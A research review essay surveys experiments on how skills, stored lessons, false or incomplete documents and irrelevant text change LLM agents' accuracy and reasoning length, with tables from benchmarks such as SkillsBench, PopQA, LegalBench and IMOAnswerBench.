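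For SkillsBench, volunteers contributed 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity. Each task came with human-written skills for that general type of problem, and automated checks rejected skills that gave away the solution. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

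That average probably overstates what a typical skill does, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Part of the gain may also have little to do with reasoning. In the ten tasks that improved most, Li and colleagues found that the useful skills contained ready-made scripts, suitable data sources and the exact file formats that the tests required. Scripts let an agent skip some reasoning, and file formats are facts rather than ways to reason.

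Skills that the agents wrote for themselves did much worse, lowering the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points in the three combinations tested. The agents sometimes failed to find their own skills, put effort into writing them that could have gone into the task, or confidently wrote down mistakes. By contrast, *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written skills often beat handmade ones. In that study, each model received the skill directly in a single prompt, so it did not have to find it. Weaker models gained more. On one group of tasks, the small Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points and GPT 5.4 gained 3.1. These figures use the better of the two skill types for each model, so they somewhat overstate the gains.

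### Does the method itself produce the gain?

Comparing a model that is given a skill with one that isn't can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of adding text. A better test adds a control, such as a wrong procedure or an irrelevant one of the same length.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same intended purpose, one useful and one "toxic", and another model attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with each. Zhang and colleagues told ACE's reflector to produce harmful lessons at every update. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared skills distilled from earlier attempts with a short plan based only on the task's instructions. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) compared model-written data-science skills with an equally long skill about office supplies.

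| Tasks | No added method | Intended method | Control | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, 30 tasks | 23.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | toxic skills |
| FiNER, financial labels | 70.7% | 78.3% | 66.7% | harmful lessons |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 26 command-line tasks | 50.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% | short plan |
| Data science, 56 tasks | 68.3% | 67.5% | 66.9% | office-supply skill |

In the first three tests, similar kinds of text produced very different results depending on what they instructed the model to do. ACE could also handle some bad advice, as it still scored 76.1% with harmful lessons at every fifth update.

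In the data-science experiment, Huang tested the skills in full and with their examples and reference notes removed in different combinations. No version differed reliably from the plain task. The skills covered routine work such as cleaning tables and choosing statistical tests, which the models probably knew how to do already. The experiment included no expert-written skill, so it can't show whether better advice would have helped on these tasks.

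Li and colleagues acknowledge that SkillsBench has no length-matched control. Extra length is still unlikely to have caused a 16.6-point gain, because irrelevant text didn't help in the experiments that tested it. Scores were slightly lower with the office-supply skill. In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a test of web-development skills, Claude Sonnet lost 4.2 points with the skills and 3.3 points with irrelevant text of the same length. GPT-5.1 lost almost nothing with the irrelevant text and about a point more with the skills.

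Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to stored lessons in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. They damaged the stored text in four memory systems, including ReasoningBank. Success usually fell sharply when they emptied the trajectories or replaced them with ones from unrelated tasks, but similar damage to the lessons had little effect in most tests. In ReasoningBank, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice, or even with strings of symbols, kept most of the gain. The pattern also appeared with newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

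Much of ReasoningBank's gain seems not to depend on the content of the lessons. It may partly come from the surrounding prompt, which presents the lessons as useful experience and includes an instruction to discuss them before acting. That instruction could make an agent more careful whatever the lessons contain. A developer could test this by keeping the instruction to discuss and removing the store of lessons.

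ACE's results with harmful lessons seem to contradict this, but its entries are much more specific. ReasoningBank tells its model to write lessons that apply across websites, and Zhao and colleagues found that vague content was one reason agents ignored lessons. An agent loses little by ignoring a lesson like "check that the results are complete", but more by ignoring the rule for telling two of FiNER's 139 categories apart. Harmful lessons also differ from meaningless strings of symbols because an agent can follow them.

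In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave models logic and mathematics problems with either the correct procedure under a different name or a different procedure under the correct name. Here too, the models' answers followed the content of the procedure more reliably than its name. The models' claims about which skill they had used were a poor guide to its effect, so the discussion of lessons that ReasoningBank prompts models to write can't confirm that a lesson affected the answer.

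Designing a fair control is difficult. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) describes a placebo for a news-writing skill. The placebo contained general writing advice but none of the rules under test. With it, one model used a form covered by those rules, involving the word "over", in 15 of 43 news briefs, compared with one brief without it. Advice about the same activity can shift the behaviour the skill is meant to change, so a control that cannot help has to be about an unrelated activity.

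### Method or missing knowledge?

Jiang and colleagues also examined how skills help by turning the same earlier attempts into either skills or "workflow memory", a cleaned-up record of the steps. Over 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with skills, 55.9% with workflow memory and 59.1% with neither, so the format made a difference. Agents given workflow memory ran out of time more often, possibly because the records preserved failed attempts and dead ends.

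A language model then read the runs and classified what each skill had contributed. It labelled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps or checks, and only 4.5% new knowledge. These labels are one model's interpretation, and the two categories overlap. For example, an instruction to skip the first two rows of a file is a step that also tells the agent something about the file.

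Other evidence suggests that missing knowledge matters more. *SkillCenter* (2026) searched a large library by keyword and gave the agent the top three skills. The agent never did better with these than with three irrelevant skills of the same length. The exact skill a task needed was decisive only when it contained conventions the model didn't know. This suggests that the shop's own exceptions procedure is worth retrieving, but a general guide to good customer service probably isn't.

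### Methods that agents ignore or misapply

Even a suitable skill can fail. Jiang and colleagues found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills. Some agents followed it mechanically, missed a condition, or kept an assumption that no longer held. In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. Some of those skills prescribed a needlessly heavy process, while others replaced a better approach that the agent would otherwise have taken. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or about four of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance may explain some of these drops.

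Agents also have to find the right skill, but opening many wrong ones along with it seems to do little harm. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but task success hardly changed (36.4% to 39.3%). Agents opened many skills, often including the right one, and related skills sometimes helped too.

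Worked examples are riskier for models trained to reason at length. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that examples taken from standard datasets significantly lowered these models' scores compared with no examples. The proposed explanation is that adapting to an example's style and format distracts a model that already knows how to solve the problem. Trajectories helped the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because they showed how a particular website or environment responds, which general reasoning cannot supply.

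*From Harm to Help* (2025) attributes some of the damage to copying. In one example, the worked problem asks for two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, that are as close together as possible. Its solution splits the digits into groups with sums near 18. The new problem also uses the digits 1 to 8 but asks about divisibility by 22. The model copied the idea and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18.

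The example is weaker than it looks, because the two sums must indeed be equal if the number uses each digit once. The digits total 36, so the difference between the sums must be even. Divisibility by 11 also requires that difference to be a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 would leave one group with a sum of 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so the difference must be zero. The model may still have copied the step without justifying it, or forgotten that the last digit must be even.

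Copying a method does more harm when the method used to work but no longer does. *Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that had learned to use a service before it changed. These agents stopped checking and kept using the old method, while agents without the experience almost always succeeded if the documentation explained everything. Agents that had done a larger number of similar tasks followed them more closely on the first attempt. Labelling the stored experience with the service's version helped little, because the agents didn't act on the label. Many corrected their mistake when the service's reply included the record it had actually saved.

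## What does a model do with a document that is wrong or incomplete?

A model will usually follow a false document if the text is plausible and nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. It is less likely to do so when it learned the fact well in training, when it has already given its own answer, or when the developer asks it to answer from its training. Step-by-step reasoning reduces errors in most tests, but false text still causes many. A true document can also lead to a wrong answer if it leaves out an exception that decides the case.

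### Two ways to write a false passage

Early studies of knowledge conflicts seemed to disagree about how often models keep a learned answer when a document contradicts it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time and a 2023 study in which they followed the document about 96% of the time.

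The 2021 study is *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues. They took questions with passages that contained the answer, and software replaced every mention of the answer with another name. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917 instead of Germany. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Longpre and colleagues measured this with the memorization ratio:

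M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio ignores the many replies that match neither. In one case, the software changed a passage's translation of "el pollo loco" from "the crazy chicken" to "Chile", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

These results vary a lot, which a single average doesn't show. Longpre and colleagues mainly tested a version of T5, an older text-generating network, that they had trained to answer questions from search results. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a network with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

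The model's tendency to ignore passages came partly from training. It was stronger when the training passages were less relevant to the questions. Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used whole passages written to support a false answer. The researchers asked a model a question, had it explain its answer, and then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. One such passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a royal palace and a government website. Another model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which the tested model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, because its belief didn't seem firm.

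When ChatGPT received only two false passages with a question from PopQA, a dataset about less well-known facts, it rarely kept its learned answer. Among the cases in which it chose either its learned answer or the passages' answer, it kept its own in 3.7% and gave the passages' answer in the other 96%. GPT-4 kept its learned answer in 8.9% of such cases, and the eight models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions take several steps to answer, one small model kept its learned answer in 44.9%.

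Xie and colleagues had already explained most of the contradiction, because they also tested the same models on passages with swapped names. The models then mostly kept their learned answers, particularly ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. In one example, the altered passage makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Passages written from scratch don't contain such leftover clues to the original answer.

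In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, the same change that made attention heads switch roles in Gemma-2b. The probability of the document's answer rose in all 31 open models they tested, by between 0.01 and 0.57, with a median of 0.19. The passage's coherence may not be the only reason. In the larger models of one older family, Pythia, unrelated prose between the statement and the question had a similar effect, but in other families it often lowered the probability.

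Retrieval systems are more likely to return the persuasive kind of false passage. The shop's old returns policy was once correct, so its examples, its form and its 60-day limit all agree. A typo in the current policy would be easier for a model to catch, because the rest of the page would still point to a 30-day limit.

### When the documents disagree

A search often returns several passages, and some may support what the model already believes. Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported the model's learned answer and how many contradicted it. With one of each, ChatGPT kept its learned answer 43.0% of the time and GPT-4 65.4%. With one supporting and two contradicting, the rates were 30.0% and 50.3%. With two supporting and one contradicting, they were 86.2% and 91.0%.

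Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the models favoured evidence that agreed with what they already knew. The term is a little harsh, since prior knowledge is a sensible way to choose between two contradictory sources when nothing marks either as more reliable. Relying on that knowledge would be a fault if the developer had retrieved the documents because it was out of date.

The study also found that the order of the passages affected some models' answers, which is harder to defend. PaLM2 kept its learned answer 38.6% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72.2% when the false passage came first. For Llama2-7B, the figures were 33.3% and 82.8%. Both models tended to follow the last passage, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the first and GPT-4's answers hardly changed.

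Splitting the evidence also affected which passage ChatGPT relied on. On StrategyQA, the researchers broke the passage it had relied on into separate facts and left the opposing passage whole. ChatGPT switched to the whole passage in 38.2% of cases. This is a concern for retrieval systems, which routinely cut documents into chunks. The models tested are from 2023, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones, but a developer can easily repeat the tests by reordering or splitting the same passages.

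Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* that paraphrases of a claim persuaded models more than simple repetition or added detail. Several pages that make the same mistake in different words may therefore mislead a model more than copies of one page.

### Current models and a single false sentence

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally into three groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. The false document was one confident sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In another, the conversation already included the model's own answer from an earlier run, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. Jeripity Venkata also ran a smaller experiment with 100 questions, instructing the models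 to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
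| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The last column seems to leave out replies that gave neither answer, so it isn't fully comparable with the others. This matters most for DeepSeek, which gave neither answer in a quarter of its replies in the middle condition. When it did give one of the two answers in that condition, it followed the document about 72% of the time, so the instruction to use its own knowledge may have made little difference.

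Models followed the false sentence less often when it concerned a well-known fact, but mainly after they had given their own answer. In that case, GPT-5.5 followed it on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about popular ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for well-known facts, which contradicts its table.) The drop from obscure to popular subjects was similar for Claude and DeepSeek, larger for Llama and almost absent for Gemini. When given the false sentence alone, every model except Llama followed it at least 94% of the time, even on popular subjects.

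Jeripity Venkata sorts conflicts into three "regimes". The document's quality matters most when the model sees a single document, and the model's certainty matters most when the document competes with an answer the model has already given. Instructions that name a source outweigh both. This is a useful way to sort earlier studies, and it explains why their rates shouldn't be compared directly. The experiment supports some parts of it better than others.

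The effect of instructions is the best supported. GPT-5.5 followed the same sentences 100% of the time when told to use only the document and 6.1% when told to use its own knowledge. That 94-point gap, on the same 100 questions, is too large to be due to chance or scoring. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that wording alone can have effects this large. Replacing a plain question about a country's capital with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer by up to 95 points.

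The effect of prior commitment is less certain. The second condition added the model's earlier answer, but it also told the model that a new source disagreed, which could make a model more careful by itself. GPT-5.5 still followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single message only reminded it of its answer. That version had neither the earlier conversation turn nor the remark about disagreement, so it can't show which of them mattered. Testing a conversation with the earlier answer but without the remark would separate their effects.

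The study provides no direct evidence about document quality, because every document was the same kind of short assertion. Some were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. The framework's account of document quality relies on the earlier work by Longpre and Xie.

Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of the "conflicts" a model gave up an answer that was already wrong. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes a similar point about the memorization ratio, which can't distinguish trust in the document from ignorance of the fact. But ignorance explains only part of the result here. In the single-message version, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the 279 questions it had answered correctly without a document, and Claude did so on 93.2% of 234.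 Llama came closer to the desired behavior, following the false sentence on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of the rest.

A statement followed immediately by a question looks like a reading exercise, and a person might also answer from the text without believing it. The near-100% rates therefore show what models do by default with an unexplained sentence. They are weak evidence of how models treat a long help page with a date and a source. Most of the questions are also about films, books and similar works, so a developer who wants the rate for returns policies has to measure it on those policies.

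How often a model keeps its learned answer in a conflict can vary widely with the type of fact. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested seven models that read both text and images, using only facts that each model had recalled correctly without a conflict. Ministral-3-14B kept its learned answer in 91.1% of cases for questions about which country a building is in, but in only 7.0% for questions about a celebrity's year of birth. Gemma-3-27B kept its answer in 3.6% of the building cases and 1.5% of the birth-year cases.

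The way the question presents its subject can matter just as much. Given the same false document, Gemma-3-12B kept its learned answer about the country 2.2% of the time when the prompt named the building, and 83.0% of the time when the prompt included a picture of it instead. Paraselli and colleagues traced this difference to timing within the network. When the prompt gives a name, early attention to the document weakens the recall of stored facts in the feed-forward networks. A model takes more layers to recognise a picture, and by then it is too late for the document to weaken that recall.

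### Does reasoning protect against false text?

A model that writes out its reasoning may notice that a document contradicts what it knows, or it may build a long argument on a false premise. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, tested which of these happens with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, whose reasoning a developer can switch on or off.

Their dataset, SciAux, contains 6,828 multiple-choice questions from a collection of school questions about science and language. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful snippets, two irrelevant ones and two misleading ones, averaging about 35 tokens each. In one question, the model has to choose whether describing a restaurant as so crowded that nobody goes there anymore is a paradox or an apostrophe. A helpful snippet defines paradox correctly, while a misleading one defines it as exaggeration for effect.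 The table shows the share of correct answers. For prompts with a single misleading snippet, the figures are for the more harmful of the two.

| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen, thinking off | Qwen, thinking on | Hunyuan, thinking off | Hunyuan, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 83.1% |
| One misleading | 74.3% | 77.3% | 63.5% | 68.6% |
| Two misleading | 74.9% | 77.0% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
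| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% | 93.0% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more vulnerable to misinformation. One misleading snippet lowered Qwen's score by 18.9 points with thinking on and 12.0 with it off. Qwen's higher starting score with thinking doesn't explain the difference, since the net loss was 20% of its correct answers with thinking and 14% without it.

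False text removed most of the advantage of thinking in these results, but thinking still gave the higher score with every kind of snippet for Qwen. It did so for Hunyuan too, except with two misleading snippets, where thinking lowered the score by about one point. A developer who expects some bad documents would therefore get better accuracy from Qwen by leaving thinking on.

The last row of the table suggests that thinking is most useful when a model has a correct source to weigh against a misleading one. With the less harmful misleading snippet alone, Qwen scored 79.9% with thinking and 76.2% without. Adding a correct snippet raised those scores by 13.1 and 9.6 points, respectively. Hunyuan gained 12.1 points with thinking and 4.7 without.

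In some of the "errors", the models reasoned soundly from a false premise. The prompt presented the snippets as background knowledge, without any warning that a definition might be wrong. A pupil given the same definition by a teacher would probably use it. The models reasoned at greater length with misleading snippets than with helpful or irrelevant ones, so they may have detected a conflict and tried to resolve it. The extra reasoning didn't restore their accuracy, so a long trace isn't a sign that the model has checked the document successfully.

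Zhao and colleagues also sorted the ways in which thinking led to a wrong answer into five classes:

- Over-analysis: the model concentrates on a minor detail and misses the main point.
- Misapplication: it recalls a correct rule but applies it where it doesn't hold.
- Flawed execution: the reasoning reaches the right conclusion, but the final answer is different.
- Factual error: the model relies on something false that it recalled or made up.
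- Indecision: it finds several possible readings and picks one almost arbitrarily.

Over-analysis and misapplication were prominent in both models, and Hunyuan made more factual errors. However, these error classes seem to describe runs without any snippets. Zhao and colleagues selected questions that a model, given no added text, answered correctly with thinking off but incorrectly with it on. These were only about 1% of the questions for Qwen and 7.5% for Hunyuan. The classes show how thinking can go wrong by itself, but showing how a false document misleads the model would require a similar analysis of the runs with misleading snippets.

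Evidence from stronger models is less direct. Paraselli and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step, but this did little to close the gap between names and pictures. Fouilhé and colleagues found that versions of Ministral-3 trained for reasoning relied on memory about 5 points less than the untuned versions. However, their main scoring method read only the first ten tokens of each reply, too few for any reasoning. A test of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on legal questions, using documents that were true but incomplete, provides better evidence.

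### True documents that leave out the deciding rule

A legal search may find a statute but miss the court decision that limits it. The talk *Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026) reported a test of three frontier models in that situation. Each model answered 239 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, with and without legal texts supplied by a search system. Software blocked the decision that Murugapandian considered controlling for each task. Each condition was run with three styles of instruction, for a total of 4,302 runs.

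Overall accuracy was 87% without documents and 78% with them. DeepSeek R1 fell from 85% to 76%, GPT-5 from 86% to 78% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81% to 75%. Both overall figures are higher than the three models' averages (84% and about 76%), so they probably describe a combined vote. Accuracy dropped even though all three models can reason at length before they answer.

Almost all of the loss came from the 94 questions about hearsay, on which accuracy fell from 77% to 56%. Accuracy fell by 2 points on 50 questions about whether a court has authority over a defendant, and it didn't change on 95 questions about trademarks, for which no overriding rule exists. (In *Reasoning Over Recall*, a post about the same study, Murugapandian wrote that all three tasks got worse, but the slides show no change for trademarks.) The study includes no statistical tests, but a drop of 21 points on 94 questions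 would rarely happen by chance.

Murugapandian calls the effect "statutory myopia" and explains it using the Supreme Court's decision in *Crawford v. Washington*. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Rule 803 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets courts admit some kinds of hearsay, such as a remark made in the excitement of an event. *Crawford* held that the Constitution can still bar such statements when they amount to testimony against a defendant. On this account, the models recalled *Crawford* when they had no documents, but when they were given Rule 803, they applied only that rule.

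This explanation has a problem. *FramingQA* (2026), which uses the same 94 questions, describes the LegalBench task as deciding whether evidence meets the definition of hearsay. *Crawford* concerns whether a court may admit a statement, and a statement can be hearsay whether or not the court admits it. If the correct answers follow the definition, remembering *Crawford* couldn't have helped the models. Murugapandian, however, describes the task in *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* as deciding whether evidence is admissible. The retrieved rules may have led the models to judge admissibility instead of applying the definition, for example by answering "no" because an exception applied. True text would still have made the answers worse, but the absence of *Crawford* wouldn't be the cause.

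A third condition, with both the statute and the decision in the prompt, could test this. If accuracy recovered, the missing decision probably caused the drop, and if it stayed near 56%, the statute itself was distracting the models. Murugapandian's review of 25 failed hearsay answers gives some support to both explanations. The retrieved text was relevant but incomplete in 60% of them and not relevant enough in the other 40%. The blocked search is a worst case by design, since a real system would sometimes find the decision.

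The size of the loss also depended on the instructions. Models told to interpret the law strictly by its ordinary meaning lost up to 12.1 points, while those told to consider fairness and real-world consequences lost as little as 3.8. An instruction to stick to the text probably also makes a model less likely to look beyond the text it has received.

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and Park (2026) tested whether models decline to answer questions about fire-safety regulations when a key provision is missing. In these regulations, one answer may depend on several linked documents. Models with extra training in the field were more likely to make something up. Such training may make a model familiar enough with the regulations to fill a gap plausibly, but without the exact text needed to fill it correctly.

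The shop's assistant has the same gap in its context if the search returns the 30-day policy without the exceptions procedure. The policy is current, true and relevant, but on its own it leads the assistant to refuse the lamp return. A legal model might have learned a famous court decision in training, but the assistant's training didn't include this shop's rule about late deliveries.

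## Does text with no bearing on the question change how the model reasons?

Unrelated text usually makes a reasoning model write less before it answers, mainly because the model stops checking its work sooner. With fewer checks, accuracy often stays the same on easy problems but tends to fall on hard ones. Researchers disagree about how much harm prompt length does by itself.

### One problem in four settings

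The Shakespeare experiment was one part of a larger study by Rodionov and colleagues, who gave five models the same problems in four settings:

- Alone: the prompt contains only the problem.
- After the plays: 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, labelled "Old data", come before the problem.
- One of two: the prompt contains two independent problems, and the model has to solve both.
- Later turn: the model has already answered a different problem in the same conversation.

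The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. Each cell in the table shows accuracy, then the average number of reasoning tokens per problem.

| Model and test | Alone | After the plays | One of two | Later turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 74.5%, 28,771 | 67.8%, 16,415 | 62.4%, 20,165 | 67.0%, 17,404 |
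| Gemma 4 31B, olympiad | 72.7%, 9,240 | 67.0%, 6,252 | 52.8%, 5,635 | 71.0%, 7,530 |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad | 73.8%, 24,180 | 64.0%, 11,876 | 64.0%, 17,408 | 69.3%, 19,831 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad | 82.8%, 23,090 | 80.3%, 19,879 | 67.0%, 13,653 | 82.5%, 21,693 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | 74.8%, 29,615 | 70.8%, 23,380 | 65.0%, 19,630 | 72.8%, 30,421 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, science | 85.1%, 12,364 | 82.1%, 6,939 | 83.6%, 7,279 | 83.8%, 4,722 |
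| Gemma 4 31B, science | 84.1%, 3,638 | 82.6%, 2,047 | 79.8%, 2,219 | 78.5%, 1,353 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 78.3%, 10,762 | 57.6%, 3,711 | 64.0%, 7,466 | 72.5%, 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, science | 89.6%, 12,927 | 89.6%, 10,922 | 89.4%, 7,918 | 88.7%, 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, science | 81.6%, 11,121 | 78.0%, 7,619 | 70.7%, 7,635 | 73.2%, 4,669 |

The added material shortened the traces in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Kimi K2, which wrote slightly more on olympiad problems in a later turn. The largest reduction, 74%, was Gemini's on science questions in a later turn, where its accuracy fell by less than a point. gpt-oss-120b lost much more accuracy. With the plays in the prompt, its olympiad traces shrank from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. On the science questions, the plays lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points but did not lower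 Gemini's.

The setting with two problems produced some of the largest losses, but it is a weaker test of how irrelevant text affects reasoning because the model has twice as much to do and may divide its effort between the problems.

Even a short piece of irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, adding a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer additions cut them by half. A single irrelevant chunk from a search can be a few hundred tokens long.

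The strange language of the plays doesn't seem to be the cause. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with theorems and proofs from olympiad mathematics, gpt-oss-120b wrote 11,055 tokens and scored 63.5%, almost the same as with Shakespeare. They didn't choose theorems to help with the particular problem, so the experiment can't show what happens when a search finds helpful text.

The effect was strongest when the model reasoned at length. With the plays, Qwen3.5-27B's traces on MATH-500 shrank by 53%, while its replies with thinking switched off shrank by only 19%. Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, run 50 times on each of 30 olympiad problems, lost accuracy mostly on the medium and hard ones.

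### Why the traces get shorter

Most of the shortening came after the model first stated a possible answer, where it would normally recheck its work. Rodionov and colleagues located this point in each of Qwen3-32B's MATH-500 traces to check whether the traces were shorter because the model found the answer faster. With the plays, the model reached that point 12% sooner, but the rest of the trace was 36% shorter and accounted for about nine tenths of the missing text.

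The content of the traces might still explain the difference, since a clean derivation gives less reason to recheck. A resampling test removed this possibility by keeping the trace the same:

1. Take traces that the model wrote with unrelated text in the prompt.
2. Delete the last 64 tokens of each, which leaves the reasoning almost finished.
3. Place the remaining trace after the same problem, with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt, and have the model write 64 new tokens.

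The table shows how often the new tokens ended the reasoning or contained a word that often introduces a check.

| New tokens included | No added text | 128 tokens of plays | 16,000 tokens of plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the reasoning | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |
| "Alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |

In one trace, the model had just counted nine divisors of 196. Without added text, it rechecked the count, but with 16,000 tokens of plays added, it gave the final answer instead.

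The results were weaker in the other two models tested this way. In Qwen3.5-27B, the share of traces that stopped rose from 3.1% to 11.0% with the plays. In Gemma, the share was 16.1% with or without the plays, although an earlier turn of conversation raised it to 32.9%. The plays still shortened Gemma's full traces by 36%, so they must have affected the model before the last 64 tokens.

A second test measured Qwen3-32B's confidence in its partial solutions. The researchers again removed the last 64 tokens of each trace, then inserted a sentence that made the model rate its solution so far. It almost always chose one of the top two ratings, so they counted how often it chose the highest, "almost certain". For traces originally written with the plays in the prompt, the model chose that rating 41.2% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem and 85.4% of the time when it also contained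 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. They didn't compare the ratings with how often the solutions were right, but the partial solutions were identical in both cases, so adding a play to the prompt can't have made them more reliable.

In the third test, they took finished olympiad traces written with the plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again." The model then continued with the plays either kept or removed. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and to 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. It wrote about 4,000 further tokens without the plays and 1,800 with them. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and to 69.3% without them, a difference of only about three problems, but it also wrote roughly twice as much without them.

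In each test, the model had the same reasoning to build on and only the surrounding text differed, so more efficient solutions can't explain the results. The unrelated text itself made models more likely to stop and more confident in unfinished work, and it shortened the checks that researchers forced them to make. How this happens inside the network is still unknown.

The accuracy gains in the third test are harder to interpret, because a forced check can raise accuracy even without unrelated text. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a cue to reconsider raised accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. Researchers would have to add the same sentence to traces written without the plays to find out how much of Gemma's recovery came from undoing the plays' effect.

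Many of the lost checks were probably unnecessary. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that models often recheck intermediate results, though this rarely changes them. That may be why Gemini could drop three quarters of its reasoning on science questions and answer almost as well. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where models gave up early because they overestimated how many tokens it needed.

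### Attempts to restore the checking

Asking the model for more care, the simplest remedy, did not reduce the effect. Rodionov and colleagues demanded the "absolute maximum" reasoning effort in the prompt and told gpt-oss-120b to test its logic against every edge case. The model wrote 27,525 tokens on olympiad problems alone and 13,494 when the problems followed the plays. That is 51% fewer, the same reduction as with the ordinary prompt.

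After the plays, however, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma, but fell from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b. The differences are between 9 and 16 problems out of 400, so chance may explain some of them. The prompt may still be worth trying, but a developer should judge it by accuracy rather than trace length, since Qwen's traces became slightly shorter while its accuracy rose.

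The researchers also trained the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT further, because they suspected that long, unrelated prompts differ too much from the ones on which models learn to check their work. They used a tenth of the model's original reasoning data and added Shakespeare or unrelated conversation to about three quarters of the examples.

The extra training mostly stopped the traces from getting shorter. Before it, 32,000 tokens of plays shortened the model's average MATH-500 trace from 2,671 tokens to 1,908. After it, they shortened the average only from 2,869 to 2,806. The plays still lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%, and 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation lowered it to 89.8%, so shorter traces can't be the only cause of the errors. The training text was of the same kind as the test text, so the result may not carry over to help pages.

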